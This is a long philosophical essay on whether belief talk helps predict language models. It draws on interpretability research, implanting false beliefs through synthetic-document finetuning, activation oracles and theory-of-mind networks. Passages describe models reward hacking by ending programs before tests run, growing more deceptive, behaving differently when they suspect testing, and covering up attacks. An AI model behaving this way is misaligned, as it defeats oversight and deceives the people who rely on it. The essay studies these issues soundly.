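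### Reproducing an answer without knowing what it depends on

Even a perfect rerun may not show the engineer what she wants to know. Suppose the trading agent reads 30 documents and then buys General Motors. She reruns it and gets the same order, but she still doesn't know which document made the difference. She then runs it 30 more times, deleting a different document each time, and it always buys. Perhaps two of the documents reported the high profits, so deleting one still left the other. Trying every combination would take 2^30 runs, about a billion, or more than two years on the ideal chip if each run produces 500 tokens. But if she supposes that the agent bought because it believed profits were up, she will look for everything that could have given it that belief, delete both documents together and find out in one run.

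She could have found the pair in other ways, such as testing all 435 pairs. The belief might also be the wrong explanation, in which case deleting both documents will change nothing. Attributing the belief is useful here because it helps her decide which of a billion experiments to try first.

Reading the activations doesn't automatically settle the matter either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers can often recover information from a network's activations that the network never uses. They can also show that changing a component alters the output without learning what the component does. An engineer could know every number in the trading agent and still not know whether the one that tracks profits influenced the order.

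People who have a model's weights still ask about its thoughts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team investigates incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what they had done. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This is evidence that access to a network doesn't make such questions pointless for human researchers, though they may ask them only because they have nothing better.

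### Predicting a network from its structure

The Alignment Research Center is looking for a better way to predict a model's behavior than running it. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can measure how many randomly generated mathematics problems the language model GPT-5.6 solves by running it and counting, but he can't predict that number by analyzing how the model works. By contrast, when a result about billiard balls or prime numbers has surprised people, they have nearly always gone on to find an analysis that roughly predicts it.

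People can run even a tiny network without understanding it. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with only 10 weights, which handles lists of two, the researchers calculated from the weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. The largest network they think they more or less understand has 32 weights. Another, with 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers found parts of it that made sense, such as a unit that roughly tracks the largest of the numbers before the last one, but they could not derive its accuracy from its structure as efficiently as they could estimate it by testing random lists. Yet a single run takes only about 2,900 multiplications, so a patient person with a calculator could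 predict the network's answer to any list in a day.

The Center has made more progress with untrained networks. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies two random inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a formula gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by running the unit on random inputs would take about 85,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

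*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a whole network with random weights without running it on any particular input. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve an average squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed fewer than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

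The new method did particularly well on rare events. If something happens once in 100 million inputs, a million random runs will probably not show it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method could sometimes estimate the probability of such an event to within 30 percent, using about as many operations as the million runs. This matters because people who attribute beliefs to a model, like people who rerun it, usually assume that it will keep behaving as it has in the cases they have seen. An agent that was honest in every test could still lie in a situation nobody thought to test.

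So far the method works only for networks with random weights, which do nothing useful and which nobody would credit with beliefs. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers, and acknowledged that even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. Christiano thinks it very likely that all such behavior has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He gives about a 10 percent chance that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

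If it succeeds, the result may not look like a theory of the model's mind. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that an explanation, which an algorithm would use, might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An artificial interpreter with such an explanation could estimate how often the trading agent would mislead its clients, without running the agent and perhaps without attributing any beliefs to it. But somebody would still have to decide what to estimate, and Christiano describes one danger worth detecting in terms of belief, as a model that "only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained".

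### Why no interpreter can predict everything

Laplace's demon seems to stand outside the universe it predicts, whereas a real interpreter is part of it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that for any device that makes predictions, there is a yes-or-no question it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly.

To see why, suppose that every state of the universe leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier one. A computer will display "yes" or "no" at noon. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the computer displays "yes". The computer is asked whether the universe will be *outside* H at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in H, so it should have displayed "no". If it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, so it should have displayed "yes". More computing time won't help, and neither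 will writing the correct answer into the program. The argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics.

This rules out an interpreter inside the world that can predict everything, but it barely weakens Nozick's objection. The question the computer cannot answer correctly is in effect about its own answer, whereas the Martians only have to predict people. Wolpert also shows that for any given question, there could be some device that answers it. The proof doesn't show that the Martians need the intentional stance either, because the computer could not answer its question correctly whatever stance it took.

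A result about pairs of predictors bears more directly on AI systems. Two devices can't both be guaranteed to predict each other's answers if they can be set up independently. If devices A and B could always predict each other, someone could set up A to display the opposite of B's answer and B to display the same answer as A. Their answers would then have to be both different and the same. One device may still be able to predict the other.

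### Predicting an equal

Suppose the trading agent is negotiating over a block of shares with another firm's agent, which runs on a different model of the same size. Predicting a 500-token reply by rerunning the other model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, as many as the trading agent needs for its own reply. With ten times as much compute, it could do this several times. But if the other agent also predicts by rerunning, each simulation has to contain a simulation of the first agent, which contains another of the second, and so on without end, so no amount of compute is enough.

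The trading agent probably doesn't have the other model's weights, and it can't see the other firm's private instructions. It could consider a thousand possible sets of instructions, but it would have to run the model separately for each. The intentional stance takes much less computation. The trading agent already has to work out what to do given its own information and goals, so it can use the same ability to predict what the other model will do given its information and goals, whether or not it has a word for belief.

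Instead of attributing beliefs to the other agent, the trading agent could predict its response with little computation from statistics about how often similar agents accept similar offers. This might work better if the other agent negotiates badly. But when the other agent learns something new, such as that trading in the shares will stop in an hour, old statistics may not apply, and it helps to ask what a sensible negotiator would do with the news.

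This gives Dennett a better argument about the Martians than his claim that they would have to see themselves as believers. They can calculate what people will do because people are so much simpler than they are. They can't all predict one another this way, so they would need shortcuts for dealing with other Martians, and attributing beliefs and desires is an obvious one. The same would be true of superhuman AI systems dealing with others as capable as themselves, though they might not need the shortcut to predict us.

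### Which answer the rerunning case supports

The ability to predict any case one chooses to run is not enough to support Nozick's inference that exact prediction makes belief talk redundant. The engineer has this ability with a language model, but she still learns something from the claim that the model believes Feynman was born in New York, because the claim covers cases she hasn't run. The inference holds only for a being that has already worked out every case that matters to it.

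This weakens the observer-relative answer for today's engineers, since having a copy of the weights doesn't make belief talk useless to them. The answer is as plausible as before for an unlimited predictor. Dennett's view gains more support, because all 1,000 Feynman answers agree about New York, and anyone who has them can see this, including an engineer who can explain every rounding error that made them differ. But, as with the lectern, a real pattern need not be a pattern of belief. Whether this one is depends on what else the model does with the information.

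Rerunning a network neither supports nor undermines the human-standard answer, which doesn't make belief depend on what a predictor needs. It doesn't support the replacement answer either, because a copy of a network isn't a better vocabulary for describing it. Estimating behavior from structure might eventually produce such a vocabulary. If the Center's methods worked on a trained language model, and predicted its answers to new questions and corrections better than a list of its beliefs did, they would provide the example that the replacement answer now lacks.

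## Whether belief attributions predict what language models do

If we say that a model believes Feynman was born in New York, we should be able to predict its other behavior, such as whether it will object to a biography that says he was born in Boston, or which city it will choose for a walking tour of his childhood. If such predictions succeed across many subjects, the model's behavior contains a pattern of belief that an interpreter could miss if it only reran the model.

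### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" means something because a person wrote the original.

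Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but bibliotechnism can explain these. A program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its training text might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words come from human writing and the program keeps the structure of the original sentence. A program that picked words at random could produce the same sentence only by a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. Language models preserve far more than grammar, so their new sentences can also derive their meaning from human writing.

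New names are harder to explain. In one of their examples, a model asked to write a story that renames a historical figure calls the French revolutionary Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody in the training text used that name for him, so the model has no earlier use to borrow. On a standard theory, which they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to somebody. That intention can be the model's own if the model has intentions, but otherwise it has to come from a person.

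Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might give meaning to a new name that a language model coins. Human raters shape a model's behavior in later training, but models without that training could probably coin names just as well. The developers might intend all of the model's words to mean something, as a thermometer's maker does with its readings, but another team could build the same network just to measure how probable sentences are. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the story describes, but a random generator could have produced the prompt by chance. They find the reader most promising. But if a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before it rained, listeners could learn about the weather from the croak even though it wouldn't be a word.

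They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It seems to me that this evidence can only be weak, since a find-and-replace command that changed "Robespierre" to a random string throughout a biography would also produce a new name that seems to refer to him.

Their account of interpretationism is more useful here. On this account, a hypothesis explains behavior well if it does well enough on accuracy, power and tractability taken together. A powerful hypothesis makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and a tractable one makes predictions that are easy to derive. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is tractable but not powerful, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple wants this. If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may say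 that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation from the network's weights would be correct but very hard to use, whereas "it believes that Lu is a French history professor" easily predicts most of the answer. Even if the model invents a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

Tractability depends on who is predicting, as Nozick would point out, but accuracy and power do not. The example can also be explained without beliefs, since "professor" often occurs near "office hours". To tell the two explanations apart, we could add that Lu has given up teaching to run a vineyard. Word association would still favor office hours, while someone who attributed the new belief to the model would expect it to talk about grapes.

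### Representations and actions

Goldstein and Levinstein also look for evidence inside the network. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they take five conditions from different theories of mental representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in reasoning that follows familiar patterns. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should have arisen through a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

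Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program used to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model played those games just as well as the others, so it could not simply have memorized them.

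This is good evidence of a representation, but a paper map represents a city without believing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this account, a model with beliefs must also have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and they find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

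In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a network's training on token prediction that it does nothing else. (The trading agent example partly answers Shanahan's separate caution about systems that can't check their words against the world.) Millière and Buckner also warn that a model that passes a test but fails when the wording changes slightly may have relied on a shallow regularity in the questions.

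### Role-play and changes of context

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the strongest reasons for doubting that we can tell what a model believes. Its pragmatic definition of belief is close to Dennett's, so the doubts apply even if belief requires nothing beyond successful prediction. The researchers say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions lets us make reasonable guesses about the third. We know roughly what animals want, so we can often work out what they believe from what they do. With a language model, we are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. For example, a trading agent might buy shares because it believes profits are up and wants to make money, or because it believes they are down and wants to meet a quota for trades.

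A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Varying the situation should help show which, for example by testing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical. Researchers can run many such tests on a language model, but a new prompt may not only change the situation but also change what the model believes or start a role-play.

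The DeepMind researchers describe one case where a model seemed to be role-playing and another where its beliefs may have changed. In a test of honesty called MASK, one prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but described its own rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as if it were writing a thriller. After MASK prompts, telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. In another test, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to talk it out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suspect that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed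 about itself, in which case it was mistaken and not lying.

These cases show that a list of beliefs has to mention the context, but they don't show that belief attributions fail. Gemini dropped the secret agent role as if it had been pretending, but kept claiming to be Qwen as if it believed it. Distinguishing pretending from believing helps predict how different prompts will affect a model. If every small change of wording required a new list, the lists would soon be as long as the transcripts, but the results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suggest that highly capable models are more consistent than that.

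Chatbots pose a further problem because they act only by producing text. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that her actions contradict her words, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement to trust. The DeepMind researchers suggest studying agents, which have more opportunities to act. If the trading agent tells clients that profits are up while it sells its own shares, we have some reason to treat the sale as better evidence of what it believes.

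They also consider giving up talk of beliefs and using purely behavioral tests, such as measuring whether a model acts differently when there are more signs that it is being tested, or counting its false statements regardless of what it believes. They think this might work well in practice but would not strictly detect deception, since a model with outdated training data can say something false without deceiving anyone. They add that belief attributions are also about behavior, because they predict what a system would do in other situations. A purely behavioral test can show that a model behaves better when the prompt contains the word "evaluation". Saying that the model believes it is being tested also predicts what it will do when the clue is an implausible company name or a date that has already passed.

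### Four standards for a belief inside a network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to the shortage of behavioral evidence by proposing to look for beliefs in a network's activations, since researchers can read and change every one of them. They set four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

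The first is accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly distinguish true statements from false ones, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe that was more than 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing, even after some training on other negated sentences.

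The second standard, coherence, would have exposed this probe. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same truth value. One can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, one can check that the state doesn't mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as both even and odd. However, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that tracked truth.

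The uniformity criterion requires the same method of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as cities and plants. The use criterion requires the network to rely on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. It would be evidence of use if researchers pushed the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then recommended a newspaper instead.

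Herrmann and Levinstein say they require uniformity because it makes beliefs useful to us. If we had to search for each belief in a different place, we could not do much with them. But they allow that better tools might reveal a common method where today's probes detect only scattered signals. A superhuman interpreter might therefore find beliefs in a network where people find none. Something similar has already happened with Othello-GPT. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* notes that researchers get very different results if they look for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white".

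The same 2026 paper argues that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as true when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Acceptances guide behavior, occur on many subjects and have to fit together to some degree, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs. Unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, acceptances vary with what is at stake.

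One could test whether the trading agent believes the claim or has only accepted it by keeping its evidence fixed and varying the stakes. If it acts as though profits are up when drafting a sample report, but not when investing a client's savings, it may only have accepted the claim. An agent that believed the claim but was only 80 percent sure might also act this way, so one would need to know its confidence too. A probe trained on one kind of prompt could not settle the question, but it could show that the same internal state lies behind the report and the investment, which is hard to learn from behavior alone.

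### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can test this more directly by trying to give a model a new belief, because they know what they tried to change and can compare the model with the original. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false versions of earlier events or plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

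They compared persuasive prompts, direct edits to particular weights, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the claim is true. They used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In most cases, the new belief began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model about cakes, and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against it for four turns. A Claude model judged whether each answer fitted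 the false claim or the truth. It skipped ambiguous answers, so the results cover only answers that clearly favored one side.

Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompting changed the model's answers on related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. The models trained on documents used most of the claims in related tasks and kept to them under pressure, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Letting a different model think for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference. When the researchers told a model to pretend a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinize its own reasoning. The models trained on documents did not behave this way, which helps answer the worry about role-play.

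The blatantly false claims were less stable. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An interpreter could not predict both responses by assuming either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, so they would have to attribute different beliefs in different contexts or say that the model has no definite belief.

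The evidence from inside the models was similar. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, except for the most blatantly false ones. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model, using 20 false implanted claims, 20 true ones, and 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out, because the probe may have detected traces of the invented documents' style, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

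Later results are less favorable. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on similar documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not what they did in related tasks. This may be because a recipe includes an oven temperature, while a view about factory farming affects a task only if the model also gives the issue weight. Even so, the models failed to use the attitudes they expressed, and direct questions would not have revealed this.

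In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Models sometimes learn to "reward hack", or earn a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn this can also become worse in unrelated ways, such as being more willing to deceive people. A prompt during training that calls reward hacking acceptable can prevent these unrelated changes. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting beforehand the belief that reward hacking is acceptable would do the same.

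Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed tests of belief depth, most of them adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It praised reward hacking, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own hacks. The researchers next trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to hack. Its scores for misaligned behavior, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. Models that had learned to hack without reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. The implanted belief did not prevent the misaligned behavior, although a prompt did.

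Implanted documents could steer later learning when they did not conflict with an existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge ethical questions by their consequences. After this copy learned to hack, it gave such judgements much more often, while the original model did not. Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary training had already linked reward hacking with bad behavior too strongly for implanted documents to undo. They used only one model and one set of problems, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

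The first model may still have had the belief. Someone can sincerely believe that cheating at cards is harmless and still become less honest by doing it. Belief attributions predict what an agent will do given what it thinks and wants, and further training changes the agent itself. But developers who relied on the model's stated belief to forecast the effect of training would have been badly wrong. To make such forecasts, an interpreter needs to know about associations that the model's stated beliefs don't reveal.

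### What a model's beliefs are about

These experiments rest on the assumption that the implanted beliefs are about cakes or gravity. Dennett's example of the enriched thermostat raises the question of how far a system's connections to the world determine what its beliefs are about. The simple thermostat could have regulated a water tank instead, but each sense, piece of knowledge and ability added to it left fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt.

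Othello-GPT is near the simple end. To the network, "F5" is only a symbol. If we reflected the board across its main diagonal, F5 would become E6, and every legal game would still be legal. The rules therefore give us no reason to say that one of the network's internal states is about F5 and not its mirror image. We can say at most that the state represents some square related in a certain way to the others, much as the simple thermostat "believes" that some A is too F.

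A large language model is much harder to reinterpret. Someone who read its remarks about Winnipeg as remarks about Nairobi would have to explain what it says about snow, Canada and the price of heating, and would soon be unable to find a consistent reading. These connections are mostly between words, but newer models have other kinds. Goldstein and Levinstein point to models that process a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in a shared system of representation. The trading agent also receives prices and can spend money.

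Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the truths that its experience has made available. This is easier to apply to the agent's price feed than to its training text, which contains opposite opinions on almost everything. Even when a system is well connected to the world, some details of its beliefs remain unsettled. The DeepMind researchers imagine someone who says he left his keycard at home, and they doubt there is always a fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat.

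The trading agent is easier to move to a new environment than the enriched thermostat, because an engineer can disconnect it from the stock exchange and connect it to a simulated one without changing a single weight. The same activations would lead to orders that buy nothing. It seems most natural to say that the agent now has false beliefs about General Motors rather than true beliefs about the simulation, just as a person would have false beliefs after reading a forged newspaper. If so, what its beliefs are about depends partly on its history and normal use. An artificial interpreter that could read every activation, but knew nothing about where the inputs came from, could not tell whether those beliefs were true.

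### The gain over a belief-free baseline

To find out whether a model's behavior contains a pattern of belief, one has to compare two ways of predicting the same model. One predictor uses a list of the model's beliefs and goals. The other, the belief-free baseline, may use word associations, habits and similarities between prompts. Both have the same records of past behavior and the same computing time, and both have to predict kinds of behavior that the records do not contain. Comparing a model before and after training shows only that the training changed something.

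The belief list shows a gain if it makes the total description shorter:

length of belief list + its errors < length of baseline rule + its errors

Suppose the trading agent faces 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the baseline predicts 70 percent of them correctly. Recording the baseline's errors takes about 881 bits. If the belief list predicts 90 percent correctly, recording its errors takes about 469 bits, so the list gives a shorter total description if it is less than 412 bits longer than the baseline's rule. This test covers Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria. The errors measure accuracy, the variety of decisions measures power, and the limit on computing time keeps the predictions tractable.

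The decisions must differ enough from the records, or the baseline can do well by copying what the agent did last time. Corrections are a good test. Suppose that General Motors withdraws a report of high profits, and we record whether the agent cancels its purchase, lowers its forecast, warns its clients and changes its answer to a direct question. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, recording all four would take 4 bits per correction. If instead all four happened in 45 percent of cases and none in another 45 percent, with the remaining 10 percent split equally among the 14 mixed outcomes, recording them would take about 1.75 bits per correction, or 450 fewer bits over 200 corrections.

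A baseline that never uses the word "belief" could still learn that the four responses go together. The test would therefore also need a correction in German, a correction about Ford, and a correction from a source the agent has good reason to distrust. A rule such as "the agent cancels when a message contains the word 'correction'" would fail on all three. A rule that got them right would have to track what the agent had learned about General Motors and how far it trusted each source, so it would be a belief list under another name. If a simpler rule did just as well, users could still talk about the agent's beliefs for convenience, but a superhuman interpreter would miss nothing by ignoring them.

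The experiments with implanted facts already allow a rough version of this comparison. For events after the training data ended, the original Llama model already gave the false answer often, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising, so a false answer there is poor evidence of an implanted belief. Another belief-free explanation is that the documents merely made a subject more prominent. Slocum and colleagues found that their models sometimes brought up the implanted subject when asked what they had recently learned, about equally often whether the researchers described the information as true or false. Prominence could explain why a model mentions oven temperatures while estimating a bakery's budget, but not why it reasons as if the ovens run at 450°F.

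## What AI tools do when they interpret other AI systems

People who attribute beliefs to language models learned to talk about beliefs from other people. It would be more telling if a machine trained only to predict other agents came to track what those agents had seen, without having learned the word "belief" from anyone. Researchers at DeepMind tried something close to this in 2018. Today's tools for interpreting language models can do far more, but almost all of them began as language models, so they too learned to talk about beliefs from people.

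### A network that learned to predict agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict how artificial agents would move around small grids. The name comes from "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want. One part of ToMnet summarizes an agent's behavior in earlier episodes, and another summarizes its behavior so far in the current one. A third part uses these summaries and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move. ToMnet had no access to the agents' networks or goals, and its training data included no text.

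In one experiment, each agent had a favorite among four objects. ToMnet summarized each agent's past in just two numbers, and agents with different favorites ended up with clearly different numbers, even when ToMnet only had to predict the next move. More complicated agents needed longer summaries, in which the researchers could hardly find any structure. After the researchers penalized ToMnet for storing more information than it needed, two of the numbers encoded the kind of agent, for example whether it could see, and two others encoded its favorite object. ToMnet had also split one kind of agent into those that followed walls by a right-hand rule and those that used a left-hand rule, a distinction the researchers hadn't known about.

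Pressure to be brief can lead a predictor to use something like desires, as one would expect if Dennett is right about compression. But the same pressure produced the wall-following groups, which have little to do with what the agents want or believe.

To test whether ToMnet would account for false beliefs, the researchers made agents visit a star before going to their favorite object. These agents could see only two squares in each direction. One time in ten, the four objects changed places at random as the agent reached the star. If this happened out of the agent's sight, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, so a predictor that ignored the agent's limited view would predict a reaction to every swap.

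The researchers then built a version of the Sally–Anne test. They made an agent pass its favorite object on the way to the star, and moved the object once the agent got there. The agent became much less likely to turn back toward the old spot if it could see that the object had gone, and was otherwise as likely to turn back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns, though it overestimated the effect of moving the object when the old spot was just out of the agent's sight. Surprisingly, the results were much the same when no objects had been moved in ToMnet's training examples.

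Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own representations of the world, even mistaken ones. But ToMnet might have learned only that distant objects affect an agent's next move less than nearby ones do, a simpler explanation that also seems to fit the results. It would then predict a weak reaction to a distant swap without tracking what the agent had seen, and the predicted reaction would weaken gradually with distance, as it did.

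In a last experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they took each object to be, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted more false reports from agents that couldn't see far. This shows that a network can infer beliefs from behavior when it is trained on examples of beliefs, but not that a predictor would come up with the category unprompted. The reports also had no effect on how the agents moved, so a network could predict the movements without them.

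Later researchers have mostly been cautious about such results. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a replication that again predicted agents' paths accurately in a false-belief test, but it attributes this to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which came from false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original ToMnet's success, which came without any swaps in training. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) points out that compressing an agent's whole history into one summary loses the distant past. This matters for beliefs because someone may look for her keys today where she left them a month ago.

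Tests for language models have similar problems. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that many theory-of-mind datasets have shortcuts that a language model could use to get nearly perfect scores without extra training. Some newer predictors get their mental vocabulary from their designers. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) estimates whether its partner in a cooking game intends to pick up an onion because the researchers included that intention in a list and trained the network with the right answers.

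### Asking questions about activations

One way to interpret a language model is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named this task *LatentQA*. To create training data, they prompted a model to behave in a certain way in conversation, such as talking like a pirate, and recorded its activations. They paired these activations with questions and answers about the behavior, written by another language model. They then trained a decoder, itself a language model, to produce the answers from the activations.

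Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracles are versions of the models they interpret, with some extra training. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder symbols followed by a question in English. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation from the model under study:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that point, v is the activation it interprets, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula scales every v to the length of h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers without adjustment.

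The training set had about a million examples. It included the questions from *LatentQA* and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review was positive or a statement was true. It also included a task in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. This task needs no human labels, so researchers can make as much training data for it as they like.

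Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one set of tests, a model gave hints about a secret word but never used it. An oracle that read the model's activations named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another set, a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat all other available methods, including those that only question the model.

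An oracle can also succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the text that the model has just read and answering from that. Suppose the trading agent reads that General Motors' profits are up. An oracle might recover the sentence from the activations and report that the agent believes it, whether or not the agent does. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 imaginary people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food. They then gave each model only the person's name and asked the oracle about the facts. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent. The open-weight models were themselves inconsistent on these facts, answering over 80 percent of open questions correctly but doing little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

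Oracles are often wrong, and their answers rarely indicate uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly attribute this to the questions from *LatentQA*. Many of these concerned details of a prompt that may have left no trace in the activations, so training on them may have rewarded guessing. To write new questions, they had a Claude model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second half whose answers could not be inferred from the first half's text but might be from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where chance is 0, though it still frequently made things up.

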